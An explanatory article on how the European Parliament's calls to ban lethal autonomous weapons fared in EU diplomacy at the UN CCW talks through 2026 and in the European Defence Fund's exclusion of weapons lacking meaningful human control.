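The published totals do not show how each group voted, but the committee vote suggests that much of the opposition came from the left. The social democrats, the Greens and the left group together held about 255 of the 705 seats, close to the 274 votes against. If so, most of the opponents belonged to groups that had backed the ban almost unanimously in 2018. *Artificial intelligence*, an article on the European defence news site B2, reported that some considered the Parliament's position on human control still too weak. Some members may also have been unwilling to support any report by a far-right politician.

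### Military AI in the Parliament's legislation

In the resolution's first paragraph, Parliament asked for a common European legal framework for AI that would include military uses. The Legal Affairs Committee had already sought EU rules on AI ethics in its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), for which Paet also drafted the Foreign Affairs Committee's opinion.

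In 2024 the Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act, a general law on AI that does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The Act takes no position on a ban on autonomous weapons, leaving the matter to governments and treaties. It does prohibit social scoring, which the 2021 resolution had also asked the EU to ban.

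## What the EU did afterwards at the UN talks and in its defence funds

The EU had already stated a position on autonomous weapons before the Parliament voted in September 2018. On 27 August, its delegation told the expert group in Geneva that humans must "remain in control of the development, deployment and use" of military AI (EEAS, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2018). The delegation also wanted to prevent unspecified "harmful applications" and warned against holding back civilian research. It did not ask for a ban or a treaty, but this is weak evidence of what the governments thought of either, because the delegation was speaking on a single agenda item, the possible military uses of new technology.

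Mogherini gave the Parliament a fuller answer on 11 September. According to the EEAS summary, she said that international law applies to all weapons, and that humans must make the decisions on lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable. She regarded the CCW as the right place to regulate these weapons, and did not want the rules to hamper civilian research. Her position on human decisions was close to the resolution's. The summary does not include the demand for a binding treaty, although it does include a call for regulation that "defines the prohibited aspects of such technology". She planned to raise the subject with EU defence ministers and to keep consulting the Global Tech Panel, a group of technology experts she had first convened in June.

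The EEAS said the resolution "reflected" the position that Mogherini had set out the day before. The EU's diplomats thus presented the vote as support for what they were already doing. They had some grounds, because part of the resolution's language was already in use in Geneva. PAX records that Bulgaria, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2018, told the expert group that year that it did not consider "automated, remotely operated, and tele operated systems" to be LAWS. The Parliament's preamble excludes the same systems in almost the same words.

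### The EU's line in Geneva

The talks moved slowly after 2018. In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, and at their review conference in 2021 they extended the discussions without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This allowed the group to draft possible contents for a treaty while its members still disagreed about whether to have one.

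The EU's statements over this period changed more on prohibition than on a treaty:

| Occasion | Human control | Prohibition | Binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, August 2018 | Humans must "remain in control" | Prevent "harmful applications" | Not mentioned |
| Mogherini, September 2018 (EEAS summary) | Humans decide on lethal force and control the weapons | Define "the prohibited aspects" | Not mentioned |
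| CCW annual meeting, November 2024 | "Appropriate levels of human control" | Two-tier approach | Not mentioned |
| CCW working paper, November 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" | Two-tier approach | Not mentioned |
| CCW preparatory meeting, September 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The EU supported it in *CCW Conference 2024* (EEAS, 2024) and wanted the expert group to finish its work preferably before the end of 2025. A year later, in a paper submitted with Norway, Ukraine and six other countries (European Union, 2025), the EU expected "concrete results by the end of 2026". In a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee (EEAS, *EU Statement*), it described the approach as a path to the "possible prohibition and regulation" of these weapons.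 This wording is more cautious than the European Parliament's call for a ban seven years earlier.

How far the two-tier approach meets the Parliament's demand depends on which weapons it prohibits. If it prohibited every weapon without meaningful human control over individual targets, it would amount to the ban the Parliament called for in 2018, with extra rules. But it could also prohibit only weapons that no army could use lawfully. The Parliament's definition covers loitering munitions that search for a stored target profile, but these would then probably be regulated rather than banned, with limits on their flight time, search area and types of target.

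The EU did not use the phrase "meaningful human control" on any of the occasions in the table. Its 2024 wording was closer to that of the US Department of Defense, whose policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. Its 2025 wording matches a phrase in the draft that the expert group's Dutch chair was circulating. Such wording is easier to agree on because it lets each government decide what is appropriate, but it does less to settle how much control is enough.

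The governments very probably never adopted a formal common position under Article 29. The EU cited no such decision on autonomous weapons in its CCW statements of 2018, 2024, 2025 and 2026, although it would have been the obvious authority for the EU's stance. The EU did have an informal common position, which the EEAS was already calling "a clear and strong position" in September 2018, so EU diplomats may have thought that the Parliament was asking for something they already had.

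### Where the governments differed

Austria was already calling for a treaty in 2018. Belgium thought the most realistic option was the political declaration that France and Germany had proposed, and Bulgaria saw the declaration as a step towards something more tangible. Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia and Denmark made no statement at that year's expert meetings.

The governments also disagreed about what human control requires. According to PAX, Estonia argued that people exercise control through design, testing and deployment as well as decisions about targets, and that the most critical moment may be the decision to use the weapon at all. It added that operators can sometimes gain control over force by giving up some of their ability to adjust it, as with precision-guided munitions. The argument has some merit, since a guided missile that corrects its own course is less likely to hit a neighbouring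 building. But on this view a commander could control a loitering munition without choosing the object it hits, which the Parliament's definition was meant to rule out.

France and Germany later joined other European governments in promoting the two-tier approach. Early on 5 September 2026, the expert group agreed on its set of elements, which included a description of the weapons, a requirement for "control and human judgment", and measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. To reach consensus, the group had dropped requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable. By then, the main disagreement was over the next step.

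At a preparatory meeting the following week, the EU called the elements "an important milestone" and promised to build on them, but did not ask for a mandate to negotiate, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Austria, Germany and Spain endorsed the joint statement and then made their own statements. Austria wanted the review conference in November to adopt a negotiating mandate. Germany spoke of "moving on in this very important matter", and Spain spoke of making progress under the CCW.

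The gap was clearer in the next day's session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Ireland, which had called negotiations premature in 2018, now rejected any extension of the existing mandate and wanted a new protocol. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but was ready to work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Italy, which had begun the process "with a higher level of ambition", hoped for an agreed approach to governing the weapons and did not call for a treaty.

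A joint statement could contain only what Austria, France and Italy all accepted, which helps explain why the EU praised the elements and left the mandate alone. The need for unanimity was probably not the only reason. A new protocol would also need the consent of Russia and the United States, so even a government that wanted one might have thought a softer EU statement more likely to keep them in the talks.

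In October Austria, Belgium and Ireland went further without the other member states. Together with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, they proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee then proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol due in 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

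### The decision of November 2026

The review conference opened on 16 November with a dispute about whether and when the EU could speak. The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia wanted to confine observers to a slot at the end of the day, and to stop the whole slot if any state objected that a speaker was being political. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Ireland, which then held the Council presidency, as calling this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The week before, two smaller CCW meetings had ended without adopting their agendas because of the same dispute.

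*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Reuters, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed. The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to develop new rules within two years. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night of the talks. Supporters of a treaty first proposed negotiating a binding protocol. They then replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and by two in the morning were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".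 The final text commits the parties to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The new mandate falls short of the negotiations on a binding ban that the Parliament asked for in 2018. It doesn't exclude a ban, but any party can block one. As an observer, the EU could not have stopped the text from being weakened. Its 27 member states could have refused the final wording, but then there might have been no mandate. A diplomat from a country that supported new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

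### How much of this came from the Parliament

There is little sign that the Parliament changed what the EU said in Geneva. The EU called for human control two weeks before the September resolution, and in later years its wording differed from the Parliament's. Its diplomats cited the UN Secretary-General in 2018 and 2024, but did not mention the Parliament in any of the CCW statements.

The EU's support for prohibitions is harder to trace. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulate the others. France, Germany and other governments then developed their own versions of this two-tier approach in the expert group. The EU's position probably came from these proposals rather than from the Parliament, because the governments that promoted the approach also had to approve EU statements.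 The Parliament's resolution of January 2021, four months before the Red Cross's recommendation, had a similar structure and called for a ban on weapons outside human control and restrictions on the rest. However, that structure seems to have been a by-product of two conflicting definitions, and the resolution did not present it as a model for a treaty.

Belgium and Ireland moved much closer to the European Parliament's position between 2018 and 2026. The Belgian government answers directly to its national parliament, which had asked for a ban before the European Parliament's vote in September 2018. Ireland said in September 2026 that the problem had become more acute as armies increasingly used such systems on the battlefield. Campaigners pressed both governments throughout this period and used the European Parliament's vote as an argument. The resolution may therefore have had some effect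 through the campaigners, but the effect of one argument in a campaign that lasted over a decade is almost impossible to measure.

The European Commission sent the Parliament a formal follow-up to the 2021 resolution (reference SP(2021)223). The Commission has agreed to respond in writing to the Parliament's specific requests, so the reply alone is not evidence of influence. The Commission also could not grant the resolution's main request.

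The Parliament influenced the diplomacy most visibly by making Mogherini explain the EU's position in public, which is roughly what the Parliament's right to be consulted provides for.

### The exclusion in the defence funds

The Parliament could do more than make requests about defence funding, because it shares the power to legislate on it with the Council. In its negotiating mandate of 13 March 2018, it sought to exclude autonomous weapons from the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, which had a budget of €500 million for 2019 and 2020. The law it agreed with the Council that July excluded products that international law prohibits, but did not name autonomous weapons. Because no treaty banned them, the exclusion did not cover them.

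The Parliament got an explicit exclusion in the regulation that set up the larger European Defence Fund in 2021, with almost €8 billion for the years to 2027. Under Article 10, the fund may not pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. Binding EU law therefore includes the phrase "meaningful human control", which is missing from the EU's statements in Geneva. The Parliament's role is also much easier to see here, because it had been asking for an exclusion since March 2018 and the regulation could not become law without its approval. Some governments may have wanted the exclusion too, but they had not put it into the earlier programme.

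The wording is narrower than the Parliament's own definition in two ways. It requires only the *possibility* of meaningful control, so a weapon could arguably qualify for funding if an operator approves each target in one mode but nobody does in another. It also applies only to strikes against humans, so the fund could probably pay for a loitering munition that finds and destroys unattended radars by itself. A tank is a harder case, because the target is a vehicle with people inside.

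The regulation also allows the fund to support early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". The fund could, for example, pay for a system that detects a swarm of hostile drones and jams or shoots them down faster than a person could react. The exception resembles the one for missile defence in the 2018 resolution, and the main exclusion would mostly not have applied to such a system because it attacks machines. It is less clear whether the exception applies when a developer describes a weapon that can kill people as a countermeasure. The Commission screens proposals for ethical problems with the help of independent experts, and whether such a weapon is funded depends largely on how strictly they interpret the term.

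The exclusion covers only what the EU pays for. A member state can still develop the same weapon with its own money, and a company can take EU funding for image recognition and build an autonomous weapon in a separate project without EU money.

On 6 October 2026 Greens/EFA announced that AGILE, a newer EU defence programme, would boost European sovereignty without funding lethal autonomous weapons. The group that began the 2018 resolution was still pursuing its demand in spending laws eight years later. The announcement's headline does not specify whether AGILE's exclusion also applies to weapons that attack equipment, which the 2021 wording does not clearly cover.
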